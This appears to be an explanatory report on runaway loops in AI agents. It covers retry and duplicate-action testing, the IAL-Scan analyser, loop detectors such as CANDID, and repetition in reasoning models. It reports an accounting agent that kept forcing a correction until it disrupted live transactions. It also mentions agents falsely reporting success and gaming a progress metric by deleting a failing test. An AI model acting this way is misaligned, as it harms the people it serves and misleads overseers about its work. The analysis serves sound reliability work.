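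Xu (*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, 2026) replayed recorded model responses through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, and interrupted them at chosen points. In 200 crashes and replays, three simpler versions each repeated the action 117 times, and the full version never did. When Xu switched off only the step that checks the outside system after a crash, the software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 relevant trials it couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. Suppressing duplicates protects the recipient, but the agent may still try again if it can't find out whether its action took place.

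These safety measures slowed the full version to about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and when it couldn't save its records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A check built into one of the tools prevented some repeats with much less overhead. After lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but they never repeated a change of case status, because the tool for changing it first checked that the case was still in its old state.

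Small wording differences can also determine whether a retry is safe. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid idempotency key and a second, distracting one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time. A test should therefore use the exact messages the deployed tools return.

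### A test with repeated events

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to vary the number of times an event repeats. ReliabilityBench varies the probability of a fault. It also runs each task twice, but this measures consistency between runs rather than the response to a second event within the same run. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) also varies probability, rejecting 0%, 10% or 30% of calls at random. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) scores whether an agent notices that it has recently been repeating itself and changes course, and LoopBench concerns repetition in a model's reasoning, so both deal with repetition the model produces. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveys several more benchmarks that inject tool failures, and doesn't describe any of them as varying how many times a failure repeats.

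Building such a test isn't difficult. It needs four variables:

| Variable | Example values | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of repetitions | 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 | A history or queue that fills up |
| Spacing | All at once, every minute, or only after full recovery | A backlog that clears too slowly |
| Exactness | Identical text, a new time stamp, or new wording | Failure to recognise a repeat, or to recognise a new event |
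| Copies hit at once | 1, 10, the whole fleet | A shared limit, or copies that react in step |

When testing repeated events, it is probably easiest to overlook how exactly they repeat. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tries to open a mechanical puzzle. A failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model sees the same state again and gets no new reason to try something else. An agent can also mistake a new event for an old one. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents receive a message that a background job has switched the lock on a file. A second identical message means that the lock has switched back. Traces suggested that agents may not separate the two messages, so the paper also tests a version that states when each event happened.

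The tester first runs the system several times on its normal work, with no injected events, to learn how much its activity varies. The tester then injects events, changing one variable at a time before combining the values that gave the worst results. For every event, the tester counts the actions it causes and the further events those actions cause. The setup should include any automatic retries in the surrounding software. For example, Google's agent toolkit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. The setup also has to reproduce shared limits, so that more requests make the queue longer.

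The tester then stops the injected events, keeps the normal work running, and times how long activity takes to return to its earlier level. Switching off the normal work as well would hide failures in which that work sustains the problem. The test also needs its own limit on time and spending, because some runs won't recover. It is too slow for loops that take months, such as retraining. One alternative for those is to add noise to live predictions.

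An invented example shows how sharp the threshold can be. An agent responds to alerts from a company's servers. It takes four actions for each alert, plus one action to recheck each earlier alert in the same burst, so the nth alert causes n + 3 actions. One action in twenty disturbs a server and sets off another identical alert. The loop gain is therefore

g(n) = (n + 3) / 20

A test with a single alert looks harmless, because the gain is 0.2 and the tester sees four actions and, about one time in five, a second alert. If the tester sends five alerts at once, the total settles at eight on average, because eight alerts trigger 4 + 5 + … + 11 = 60 actions, which cause 60/20 = 3 new alerts. Sending six at once leads to about eleven in total.

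A burst of seven alerts never settles. By the time the agent has handled 17 alerts, it has caused an average of 10.2 new ones, for a total of 17.2 with the original seven, so some work remains. From the eighteenth on, each alert causes more than one other. If the agent handles one alert a minute, a burst of six ends in about eleven minutes, while a burst of seven may still be growing an hour later.

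The other variables matter just as much. If the agent finishes with each alert before the next arrives, a hundred alerts would cause only about 25 extra. If two copies of the agent both respond to every alert, the gain doubles, and three alerts at once are enough to start a runaway. These figures are averages. Some bursts of seven would die out and some bursts of five would not, so the tester should run each combination at least twenty times.

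In this example, the fix is to stop the agent from rechecking earlier alerts, which keeps the gain at 0.2 no matter how many alerts arrive. The original and repaired agents both take four actions in response to a single alert, so a test with only one alert could not distinguish them.

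## Finding unbounded loops in an agent's code

The difference between those two agents is visible in their code, because only one contains an instruction to recheck earlier alerts. Reading the code can reveal loops triggered by inputs that no tester thought to send, and it can be done before deployment. Hou and colleagues automated this with IAL-Scan, which looks for what they call infinite agentic loops. These are feedback paths on which an agent can keep taking costly actions, or keep adding to its own history, without an effective bound.

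An effective bound is a limit on turns, time, retries or money that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model deciding to stop. Nearly every agent has some mechanism for ending its run, but that mechanism may not meet both conditions.

### Exits that depend on the model

The open-source web-search program described earlier, from the bisheng project, fails the second condition. Each of the model's replies comes with a label giving the reason the model stopped writing, and the loop continues as long as that reason is a tool call. If the call is to any tool other than web search, the program adds nothing to the history and calls the model again with the same input.

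The tutorial for this search tool from Kimi, Moonshot AI's model service, has the same kind of uncapped loop, so developers may well copy the flaw. In the tutorial's sample run, one search adds 13,046 tokens to the model's input. If every search added as much and the model kept searching, it would process about 720,000 tokens in total over ten searches. After about 76 searches, the history would fill the recommended model's million-token context window, the most text it accepts at once, and the next request would fail. By then the model would have processed about 38 million tokens.

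The context window ends this loop, but nobody chose it as a limit. Some software removes even this safeguard. CrewAI's guide *Agents* explains that, by default, the framework summarises the history when it grows too long and then continues.

Another project, LiteRAG, prompts a model for a plan and retries whenever it cannot parse the reply or rejects the plan. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, a run takes 1/(1 − p) calls on average, the same formula as for a loop with gain p. The average is 1.25 calls at p = 0.2 and 10 at p = 0.9, and at p = 1 the run never ends. A new model version that formats its plans differently could raise p from 0.2 to 1 without any change to LiteRAG's code. A cap of five attempts would prevent endless runs and, at p = 0.2, would stop only one run in 3,125 that would otherwise have succeeded.

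### Limits that miss part of the loop

A fixed limit on an inner loop does not limit the loop around it. Suppose an agent may take up to 20 turns to write a report, and an evaluator makes it start again whenever the report is not good enough. The turn count resets with each attempt, so the agent can run forever if the evaluator keeps rejecting its reports. If the evaluator may reject only four reports, the agent can take up to 5 × 20 = 100 turns, because nested limits multiply as nested retries do.

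Agent frameworks supply limits, but these limits count different things. The table draws on CrewAI's guide, LangChain's *Graph API overview*, Google's *Runtime Configuration*, Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* and Docker's *Budget*.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (by LangChain) | Super-steps in one run | 25 |
| CrewAI | One agent's iterations | 20 |
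| Google's agent toolkit | Model calls in one run | 500 |
| Strands Agents | Turns or tokens in one call to the agent | No limit |
| Docker | Money, tokens or working time of all agents in a run | No limit |

A super-step is one round in which LangGraph runs every step that is ready, so several tool calls made in parallel count once. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the developer nirgi describes a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. LangGraph checks the limit only between super-steps, so the limit can't stop a loop inside a single step. If an agent built on LangGraph used bisheng's search program as its model, the framework would count the entire search loop as one model call.

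Strands Agents restarts its count with every call to the agent, so the count doesn't accumulate when a program calls the agent again after each failure. Docker's budget comes closest to the definition because it applies one limit to the combined usage of all the agents in a run, but a developer has to switch it on.

Reaching a limit doesn't always end the loop either. According to *Running agents*, OpenAI's toolkit raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit, and the surrounding program can handle that error in any way. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer caught the error and tried again, only to get the same error. One reply to nirgi shows how to resume a stopped LangGraph run with the limit raised from 50 to 200. Raising the limit is reasonable when a person has looked at the run, but a program that raises it every time has no limit.

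LangChain's help page for the *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* error suggests checking for an accidental cycle and, if the workflow is simply complex, raising the limit. LangChain also offers a separate limit on tool calls. A reply to Jewells in *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls* explains that by default this limit sends the model an error message and lets it continue, so ending the run again depends on the model.

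### How IAL-Scan works

Many agent loops are written without loop commands, so searching the code for those commands would miss them. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it from another, or define a workflow in which step A leads to step B and step B leads back to A. IAL-Scan therefore starts by translating Python code into a list of facts that has the same form for all eight frameworks it supports. The facts record what controls each repetition, where the code calls a model or a tool, what it adds to the history, and which limits and exits it contains. For bisheng, they record the model call as a costly action, the appended messages as growing state, and the label on the reply as the condition for continuing.

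IAL-Scan then links these facts into a graph whose arrows show what can lead to what, including connections that a framework makes implicitly. Next it finds cycles by looking for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where each node can be reached from every other. It ignores exits and limits at this stage because it is only checking whether a path can repeat.

Most cycles are harmless. IAL-Scan keeps those that the agent can enter and that reach a costly action or a growing history, and discards familiar types such as code that pages through search results. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what controls whether the loop continues, which may be a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. Bisheng's loop has a visible exit, but IAL-Scan does not count that exit as a limit because it depends on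 the model's label.

In the last step, a language model (GPT-5.5) reads the code relevant to the unclear cases. It can only remove candidates, for example because it found a limit, and IAL-Scan accepts a removal only if the code supports it.

### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public agent projects with 33 million lines of Python. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed each finding and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had effective limits in places that were hard to trace, such as a counter outside the loop.

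Of the 68 failures, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. The rest were mostly workflow cycles and messages that set off the same agent again. One of the tool-call failures was in a virtual assistant published by Nvidia. If the model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds an instruction to respond with real output and calls the model again, repeating this without limit until the reply isn't empty.

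LangGraph accounts for 23 of the failures, more than any other framework. This is surprising, because LangGraph has a default limit and IAL-Scan is designed to accept framework defaults as bounds. One possible explanation is that some loops are placed where the limit can't interrupt them, like the one in Nvidia's assistant, which sits inside a single function that has the form of a LangGraph step. In other projects, developers may have raised the limit, or the reviewers may not have considered it strong enough. The reviewers confirmed failures by reading code, not by triggering the loops, so some of these "infinite" loops might stop in practice.

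Hou and colleagues measured what each part of IAL-Scan contributes by switching the parts off one at a time on the 264 projects with candidates. Without the language model, a reviewer would have had to read all 340 candidates to find the same 68 failures. Without the knowledge of frameworks, IAL-Scan reported 276 loops, only 61 of which were among the confirmed failures.

The evidence for the bound check is much weaker. Without it, IAL-Scan made 70 reports and found 60 of the 68 failures. The language model's judgements vary from run to run, and three runs of the complete program found 68, 64 and 60 failures. The third run also made 70 reports, so it matched the version without the check. The bound check is the central idea of the program, but this experiment doesn't show that it adds anything to what the language model can work out from the code.

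A special program is still useful even when a general coding agent is available. Hou and colleagues gave the 264 projects to OpenAI's Codex, running on the same language model, and it found 50 of the 68 failures. It made 140 reports and used 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. The model found only 23 failures when it was given the files one by one, without an agent.

This comparison favours IAL-Scan. The 68 failures were all ones that IAL-Scan had reported, so it could only score 68 out of 68. Codex had just three minutes per project, and in 75 projects it ran out of time or stopped with an error. It would probably have found more with more time.

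### What the scan can miss

The 47 affected projects make up 0.7% of the total, but that is not an estimate of how common unbounded loops are, because the scanner may have missed some. Precision is the share of reported loops that are real, so it doesn't account for missed ones. A scanner that found one loop and missed a thousand others would have a precision of 100%.

Hou and colleagues checked 239 places in the code that only Codex or the file-by-file method had flagged, to look for missed loops. Seven were real failures, all in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had candidates. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects in the same way. The sample also contains no private code and no agents written in other languages, which could have more or fewer unbounded loops.

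Some of the confirmed loops may also be harmless in deployment, because an operator can set a limit outside the agent's code. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes such a limit for a gateway that passes an agent's requests on to a model. The gateway counts the model calls in each session and refuses any above the maximum. Its counters expire after an hour by default, so a loop with long enough pauses would never reach the maximum, but the gateway would stop a fast loop like bisheng's. Someone who analyses only the agent's repository can't tell whether such a gateway is in use.

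A loop can also run through somebody else's software, as the two booksellers' loop did. IAL-Scan analyses one project at a time, so it would not have found that loop.

Finally, an agent can make no progress even when its loop is properly bounded. Hou and colleagues exclude this case because code alone doesn't show whether a step makes progress. Suppose the agent that keeps trying to open a missing file runs under Google's default limit of 500 model calls. If each round adds 500 tokens to its history, it will read more than 60 million tokens in total before the limit stops it. A lower limit would waste fewer tokens, but it would also cut off agents that need many steps for useful work. IAL-Scan would correctly report nothing, since the limit covers the whole loop. The agent's code is the same whether or not the file exists, so only monitoring the agent while it runs can catch this failure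 early.

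## Detecting an agent that repeats itself without progress

An accounting agent at a financial-services company, with no attacker involved, ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour by repeatedly trying and failing to fix one record. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes the case. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) is a news story about the report, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in detail. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in a ledger, and it could read and change the company's billing databases. One record contained a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data. The record-formatting tool failed on it, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls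 and disrupted live transactions before anyone caught it.

That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.33 each. If each attempt had been a single call, stopping the agent after its third failure would have limited the bill to about $10. Churchill describes each attempt as a burst of calls, so the bill would have been higher than that, but still far less than $50,000.

A loop detector is a rule or classifier that checks whether a running system is repeating itself without progress. Detecting repetition takes little more than counting, but detecting a lack of progress is harder.

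### Four rules and the cases that defeat them

The simplest detector stores the agent's recent actions with their results and raises an alarm after, say, three identical pairs in a row. It would catch the agent that keeps opening a missing file at the third error. The detector has to compare results as well as actions, because an agent that presses "next page" ten times repeats its action but reads ten different pages. However, tiny differences prevent a match. If each error message carries a time stamp or a request number, no two pairs are identical, and the detector raises no alarm until a developer notices and removes those details. It would also have missed the accounting agent's loop if the agent tried a different correction each time, which seems likely because it was using brute force.

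An agent that alternates between two failing actions never does the same thing twice in a row. To catch it, a detector can check whether the recent history ends in a short repeating block, such as A B A B. This check misses cycles longer than the longest block it looks for, and irregular ones such as A B C A C B. It can also raise false alarms if it compares only the type of action. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests, edits again and runs the tests again would then look like A B A B, even if every edit fixes another bug.

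Both of these rules miss repetition when the agent rewords its queries. Suppose an agent has to find a company's 2019 annual report, which the company never put online. It searches for "annual report 2019", then "yearly results 2019", then "financial statements FY19". After ten searches it has used ten different queries and found nothing. A detector can convert each query into an embedding, as Tacheny did with model outputs, and raise an alarm when many recent queries are close in meaning. But queries for the annual reports of 2015, 2016 and 2017 are also close in meaning, and each might return a document the agent needs. And an agent that switches from searching to guessing web addresses has changed its behaviour without getting closer to the report.

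A detector can also measure progress instead of comparing actions. It watches a number that the task should change, such as failing tests, empty form fields or open anomalies in a ledger, and raises an alarm if the number hasn't improved for, say, 20 actions. This rule would probably have suited the accounting agent best, since the bad record stayed unresolved however much the attempts varied. It would also catch the ten failed searches if it counted documents found. It raises a false alarm when useful work doesn't change the number, as when an agent reads code for 30 actions before fixing its first bug. An agent can also improve the number without doing the job, for example by deleting a failing test. Many tasks, such as writing a strategy paper, have no good number to watch.

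| What the agent does | Identical action and result | Short cycle | Similar meaning | No change in progress measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps opening a missing file | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Alternates between two failing actions | Silent | Alarm | Depends on the actions | Alarm |
| Makes ten reworded, failed searches | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Alarm |
| Checks a slow job every minute (healthy) | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

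Every rule in the table fails on polling, which means repeatedly checking on a slow job. An agent that starts a 40-minute software build and checks its status every minute gets "running" 39 times. This is healthy because the build continues between checks, so the status can change without the agent doing anything new, whereas the missing file will stay missing. The agent's log looks much the same in both cases. It also may not show when healthy polling turns into a stuck run, because a crashed build's status can stay "running" forever.

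The best remedy is to remove the repetition. A tool that starts the build and returns only when it finishes, or when a deadline passes, leaves one entry in the log instead of 40. Where polling is unavoidable, a developer can exempt that status check from the rules and give it its own deadline, perhaps two hours for a build that normally takes 40 minutes. Exponential back-off also reduces the repetition. If the waits double from 1 minute to 32, six checks cover more than an hour, but the agent would not learn until minute 63 that its build had finished at minute 40.

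General security monitoring is a poor substitute for a loop detector. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) advised security teams to look for illogical sequences of tool calls and sudden spikes in the ratio of input tokens to output tokens, which may indicate an attack. The first check would miss a sensible call repeated 15,000 times, because the sequence is not illogical. The token ratio rises as the history grows, which happens in any long run, not only in a loop.

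### Rules first, then a second opinion

Since each rule has false alarms, a detector can use rules to find suspicious moments and a more discerning check to judge them. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) applies this approach to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It uses small models that can run on an organisation's own hardware. These models often can't tell whether they are making progress, so asking them at every step would be unreliable, while rules alone would interrupt legitimate repetition.

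Before the agent acts, CANDID compares the proposed action with the last five. The proposal counts as the third repeat, so two earlier matches are enough. At the standard settings, the rules flag a proposed action in any of these cases:

- It has a target on the screen, and two of the last five actions were of the same type and within a distance of 80 in screen coordinates.
- It is a scroll or a wait, and so were two of the last five actions.
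- It types text or presses a key, and the same text or key appears twice in the last five actions.
- The model's last two replies were identical, and a recent action was of the same type.
- The recent history, extended to eight actions, and the proposal end in a repeated cycle of two to four actions.

Whether the rules catch the ten reworded searches depends on whether the agent clicks on the search box before each one. If it clicks, types a query and presses Enter, each search takes three actions. The last five actions then never include more than one earlier click and one earlier Enter, and the changing text breaks the cycle, so none of the rules applies. If the cursor is already in the box and the agent skips the click, the third Enter sets off the key rule. An agent that is correctly filling in a column of a spreadsheet would also set off this rule with its third Enter.

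CANDID therefore asks the same model to confirm each suspected loop. The model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed one, and must state what has visibly changed and whether the agent is stuck. The prompt leaves out which rule applied so that the rule doesn't influence the model's answer. If the model finds no loop and no need to change strategy, the agent takes the original action. For example, an agent waiting for a program to install would trigger the rule on waits at its third wait, and the model would then have to notice that the progress bar had moved. Lee and Choi acknowledge that the rules may miss long or irregular cycles, and in that case CANDID doesn't query the model.

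Once the model confirms a loop, CANDID has it propose four new actions, with more randomness than usual. CANDID discards any that repeat the loop, can't be carried out or declare the task finished. If several remain, the model picks one.

The clearest measurement of loop recovery comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, the only one of the three models that used loop recovery alone. On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 33.4% to 35.4% with a limit of 100, or about seven more tasks in each case. Each percentage is an average of five runs, and results varied by one to two points between runs, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small.

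The other two models improved more, but their gains had less to do with loops. CANDID also checks for premature finishing. When the agent declares a task done, the model proposes further actions, and the agent may stop only if they all agree that the task is done. OpenCUA-7B used only this check and gained 3.8 points at 50 steps. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B used both parts of CANDID and went from 35.3% to 38.8%. CANDID increased that model's input tokens by 19% and its time per task by 10%, from 359 to 396 seconds.

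The false alarm rate, the share of healthy runs that a detector wrongly flags, is unknown because nobody labelled the individual steps as stuck or healthy. CANDID began loop recovery at 26.6% of the larger model's steps, in 192 tasks, and the agent completed 34 of those tasks. In 8 of the 34, every original action went ahead, so the agent evidently needed no rescue. The other 26 could be rescues or healthy runs that survived an unnecessary interruption.

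### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a healthy agent repeats its last action with probability 0.1, independently at each step. Three identical actions in a row require two repeats, which have probability 0.1² = 0.01, so a three-in-a-row rule would raise about 10 false alarms over 1,000 actions. Five in a row require four repeats, which have probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so a five-in-a-row rule would raise about 0.1 false alarms over the same 1,000 actions. Each extra repeat the rule requires divides the number of false alarms by ten and delays detection by one step.

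The false alarm rate also rises with the length of a run. About 36% of healthy 50-action runs would trip the three-in-a-row rule, and about 0.4% would trip the five-in-a-row rule. Of healthy 1,000-action runs, nearly all would trip the first rule and about 9% would trip the second.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probability. Lee and Choi found that OpenCUA-7B repeated its previous action at 7% of steps, close to the example, but the two Qwen models did so at 30% and 32% of steps. At a probability of 0.3, the three-in-a-row rule would trip 90 times in 1,000 actions and the five-in-a-row rule 8 times. The measured rates include steps where the agents were stuck, so they overstate healthy repetition. A developer setting a threshold should measure repetition only in successful runs, and repeat the measurement after changing the model.

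Independence is the weaker assumption, because healthy repeats come in clusters. Another agent might also repeat its last action 100 times in 1,000, but only while polling, when it makes 11 identical checks in a row on ten occasions. The three-in-a-row rule would then trip 90 times and the five-in-a-row rule 70 times. Raising the threshold from three to five removes 99% of the false alarms when repeats are independent, but only 22% here. Polling therefore needs its own treatment instead of a higher threshold. In a fleet, the clusters can also coincide, since one slow service may keep a hundred agents waiting at once.

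A stuck agent's repeats also cluster, because the screen hasn't changed and the failed attempts are now part of the history. The larger Qwen model repeated its previous action at 30% of steps overall. Just after a detected loop, it repeated the exact action 61.5% of the time, even after receiving a message to try something else. This clustering reduces the delay from waiting for five repeats instead of three, because an agent that is truly stuck will usually reach the fifth soon after the third.

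The CANDID experiments on the smaller Qwen model support this. With a threshold of two repeats, success was 33.0%, almost the same as the 32.8% without a detector, presumably because the interruptions disrupted legitimate work. Thresholds of three, four and five gave 34.8%, 34.9% and 35.0%. Waiting for two more repeats therefore had no measurable downside on the benchmark. At the accounting agent's average price, two more repeats would have cost about $7 if each attempt had been one call, and they would cost more if each one sent a payment.

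The position tolerance may be unnecessary. Success was highest, at 36.9%, when clicks had to be in exactly the same place to count as repeats. Lee and Choi attribute such differences to chance, which is plausible for the best of nine settings, but their results give no evidence that a tolerance of 80 works better than none.

Interrupting an agent constantly does far more harm. The larger model's success rate fell from 35.3% to 23.5% when it proposed several candidates and chose among them at every step, whether or not it seemed stuck.

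### What to do after an alarm

Giving a stuck agent more steps rarely helps. Without CANDID, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps increased the larger model's success rate by only 0.1 points and lowered OpenCUA-7B's by about one point.

The mildest response is to add a hint to the agent's next prompt, saying that it appears to be stuck and should change its approach. Lee and Choi tested hints modelled on those of another system, VLAA-GUI. The hints often failed to change the agent's behaviour, as the 61.5% figure shows, and 92.8% of cases still ended in failure. In one case, the agent kept trying to switch on a toggle, and the hint only restated the instruction. Hints still raised the overall success rate from 35.3% to 37.0%. The models tested were small, and Lee and Choi say that written feedback works well with large proprietary ones, so a hint may be enough for a stronger agent.

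Blocking the repeated action works even if the agent ignores advice, as long as the model can propose a different action, which it usually can. When CANDID had the model generate four new actions, all four were different in 47.7% of cases and all were identical in only 8.4%. One agent kept pressing the keys for "paste" although the clipboard was empty, while another of its candidate actions was to type the web address. The alternatives tended to be small variations, however. In 84% of cases, all four were the same type of action, such as clicks in different places.

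CANDID as a whole reached 38.8%, compared with 37.0% for hints, but CANDID also includes the check on premature finishing. A fairer comparison is with hints plus a written check on finishing, which reached 35.8%. This favours choosing among candidate actions over written feedback, though it doesn't isolate the effect of blocking. Of the 192 tasks in which CANDID began loop recovery, 82% still failed.

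CANDID also lets the original action go ahead if all the new candidates repeat the loop. Overall, the agent kept its original action in 43% of attempted recoveries, so such a system still needs a turn limit.

Breaking a loop can also turn a visible failure into a hidden one. When CANDID ran with the check on finishing switched on, the larger model reached its step limit in about 117 tasks per run instead of 135, but it wrongly reported success in about 105 instead of 97. Lee and Choi also saw some failures shift from loops to false success with loop recovery alone. In the accounting case, a false report that the ledger was in order could be worse than a stuck agent, because nobody would know to look for a problem.

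A developer can instead return the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its history and files from before the loop began. This removes the failed attempts from the history, which may make another repeat less likely. But it also removes the agent's knowledge that the approach failed, so the software should carry over a short note about what not to try. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo actions such as sending an email or paying for a call. It can also cause damage in a shared system. Restoring the company's billing databases to an earlier state would have erased other people's transactions along with the agent's. The CANDID experiments didn't include checkpoints, and the argument for them is based on reasoning like this rather than on measured success rates.

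Handing the problem to a person is the most promising response when the agent lacks something it can't obtain, such as a password or the correct value for a damaged record. The agent can still continue with other work, as the accounting agent could have done by setting the bad record aside for a person and going on to the next anomaly. But handover works only if there are few false alarms. If 100 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and behave as in the independent example, a three-in-a-row rule would send people about 1,000 false alarms a day, and a five-in-a-row rule about 10. Requests may also arrive all at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout.

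Halting the run limits the loss, though it doesn't restore progress. Churchill, whose firm runs its own fleet of agents, argues for a cap on spending and call rate that the software checks before each paid call. When the agent reaches the cap, the software halts it and alerts a person. Had the agent been halted at the 200th call, the run would have ended within 48 seconds and cost the company about $670 at the average price per call. Churchill is too harsh in dismissing billing alerts because they arrive after the money has gone. Somebody who acted on an alert after five minutes would have prevented more than 90% of the bill. An automatic halt, however, doesn't require anybody to be available that quickly.

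Halting an agent is also risky if it has finished only part of a change, such as debiting one account without crediting another. Churchill also recommends giving agents less authority. If the accounting agent could only have proposed corrections for a person or a second check to apply, its loop would have wasted money without disrupting transactions, and stopping it at any moment would have been safe.

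A mistaken hint wastes a few tokens, while a mistaken halt can waste hours of work, so the two should have different thresholds. A developer might send the agent a hint after three repeats, block the action after five, and halt the agent after ten, with lower numbers for actions that spend money or can't be undone. Polling would need to be exempt from all three thresholds and have a deadline instead.

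## Repetition loops inside a model's own reasoning

Those thresholds all count actions, so they can't detect a model that gets stuck before it acts. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers or calls a tool. If that chain starts repeating, the agent's log shows only a long pause.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model, got stuck on a competition problem about sorting the letters A to L into six two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated the same statement without stopping.

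### How repeated text reinforces itself

A model's output becomes part of its input, so each repetition of a sentence can make another more likely. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this effect by giving eleven open models the same passage up to 200 times in a row and recording the probability that each next token would continue the repetition. The odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then mostly kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, the typical odds ranged from about 400 to 1 in a Llama model to more than 60 million to 1 in a Gemma model.

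A model repeats a sentence only if it repeats every token, so the probability of another repetition is the product of the token probabilities. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a 0.99 probability of being repeated, the probability of repeating the whole sentence is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the loop lasts four or five more repetitions on average. At 0.9999 per token, the probability is 99.8%, and the loop lasts about 500 more repetitions on average.

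Top-p sampling, a common setting, can make a loop impossible to escape. It keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to make up, say, 90% of the total probability. If the token that continues the loop has at least 90% by itself, the model can't pick any other. With this setting, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had become inescapable by the last ten repetitions, compared with none without it.

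*Circular Reasoning* traces the growing confidence to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the two models examined closely, attention concentrated on the first few tokens of the text and on the most recent ones. Once repetitions fill the recent part, the model relies mostly on copies of one sentence, predicts that sentence with more confidence, and adds another copy, which sustains the loop.

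### From an impasse to a loop

The paper distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a number loop, the model repeats digits, often because the task produces them. For example, a long calculation may correctly yield a row of zeros, which fills the recent text until the model can't stop writing them. In a statement loop, the model repeats whole sentences. Number loops affect all kinds of language models, while statement loops mostly affect models trained to reason.

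A statement loop usually begins with an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but keeps reasoning. It writes many sentences that begin with "But", "Wait" or "Maybe", which at first repeat the same few ideas in different words. When the researchers sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal states, they found that the groups began to recur well before the wording did. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 healthy runs, attention to words like "Wait" peaked just before the repetition began. That makes these words a useful warning sign, but they could be a symptom of the impasse rather than a cause of the loop.

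Pipis and colleagues explain why a model can repeat itself when it can't identify the correct next step. Suppose a model's training examples take the correct step 70% of the time and start over 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Starting over, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, so a model that always picks the most likely option will start over forever. A small model trained on a maze-like puzzle with these proportions got stuck this way.

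Whether a model gets stuck depends on the model as well as the problem. The researchers gave OpenThinker's unfinished reasoning to QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs OpenThinker had learned from. QwQ continued from just before the final loop and made substantial progress.

### How often models loop

*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems, with 100 for each of seven tasks: square roots, long division, Newton's method, the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, logical paradoxes and path planning. The instructions require models to write out every intermediate step. The table gives the lowest and highest loop rates in each group of models. The open models ran at a medium level of randomness, and the hosted models, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, ran at their default settings.

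| Models | Number loops | Statement loops | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models | 9–30% | 4–45% | 15–62% |
| 8 open models not trained to reason | 14–25% | 0–3% | 16–25% |
| 6 hosted models, reasoning on | 4–19% | 0.3–5% | 5–23% |
| The same 6, reasoning off | 7–19% | 0–1.4% | 7–21% |

LoopBench is a stress test. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, no model looped in more than 10% of runs, and most of the hosted models never looped. LoopBench's number-loop rates may be slightly too high, because the rule counts any run of repeated digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop. One of the sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop for any model that treats each digit as a separate token.

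These are mostly 2025 models, but newer ones loop too. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in 46 of 384 runs of Google's Gemma 4 models. All 46 came from four prompts that asked for long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loop rate of 28.8% for Qwen3.6-27B on inputs designed to cause loops.

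A milder form occurs in Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The notes *Answer Thrashing* describe cases from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) in which the model repeatedly wrote an answer that contradicted its own reasoning. In one case it kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had calculated 405 or 810. It usually recovered, but sometimes it returned an empty answer. All this evidence shows that loops persist in 2026 models, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

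### An early warning

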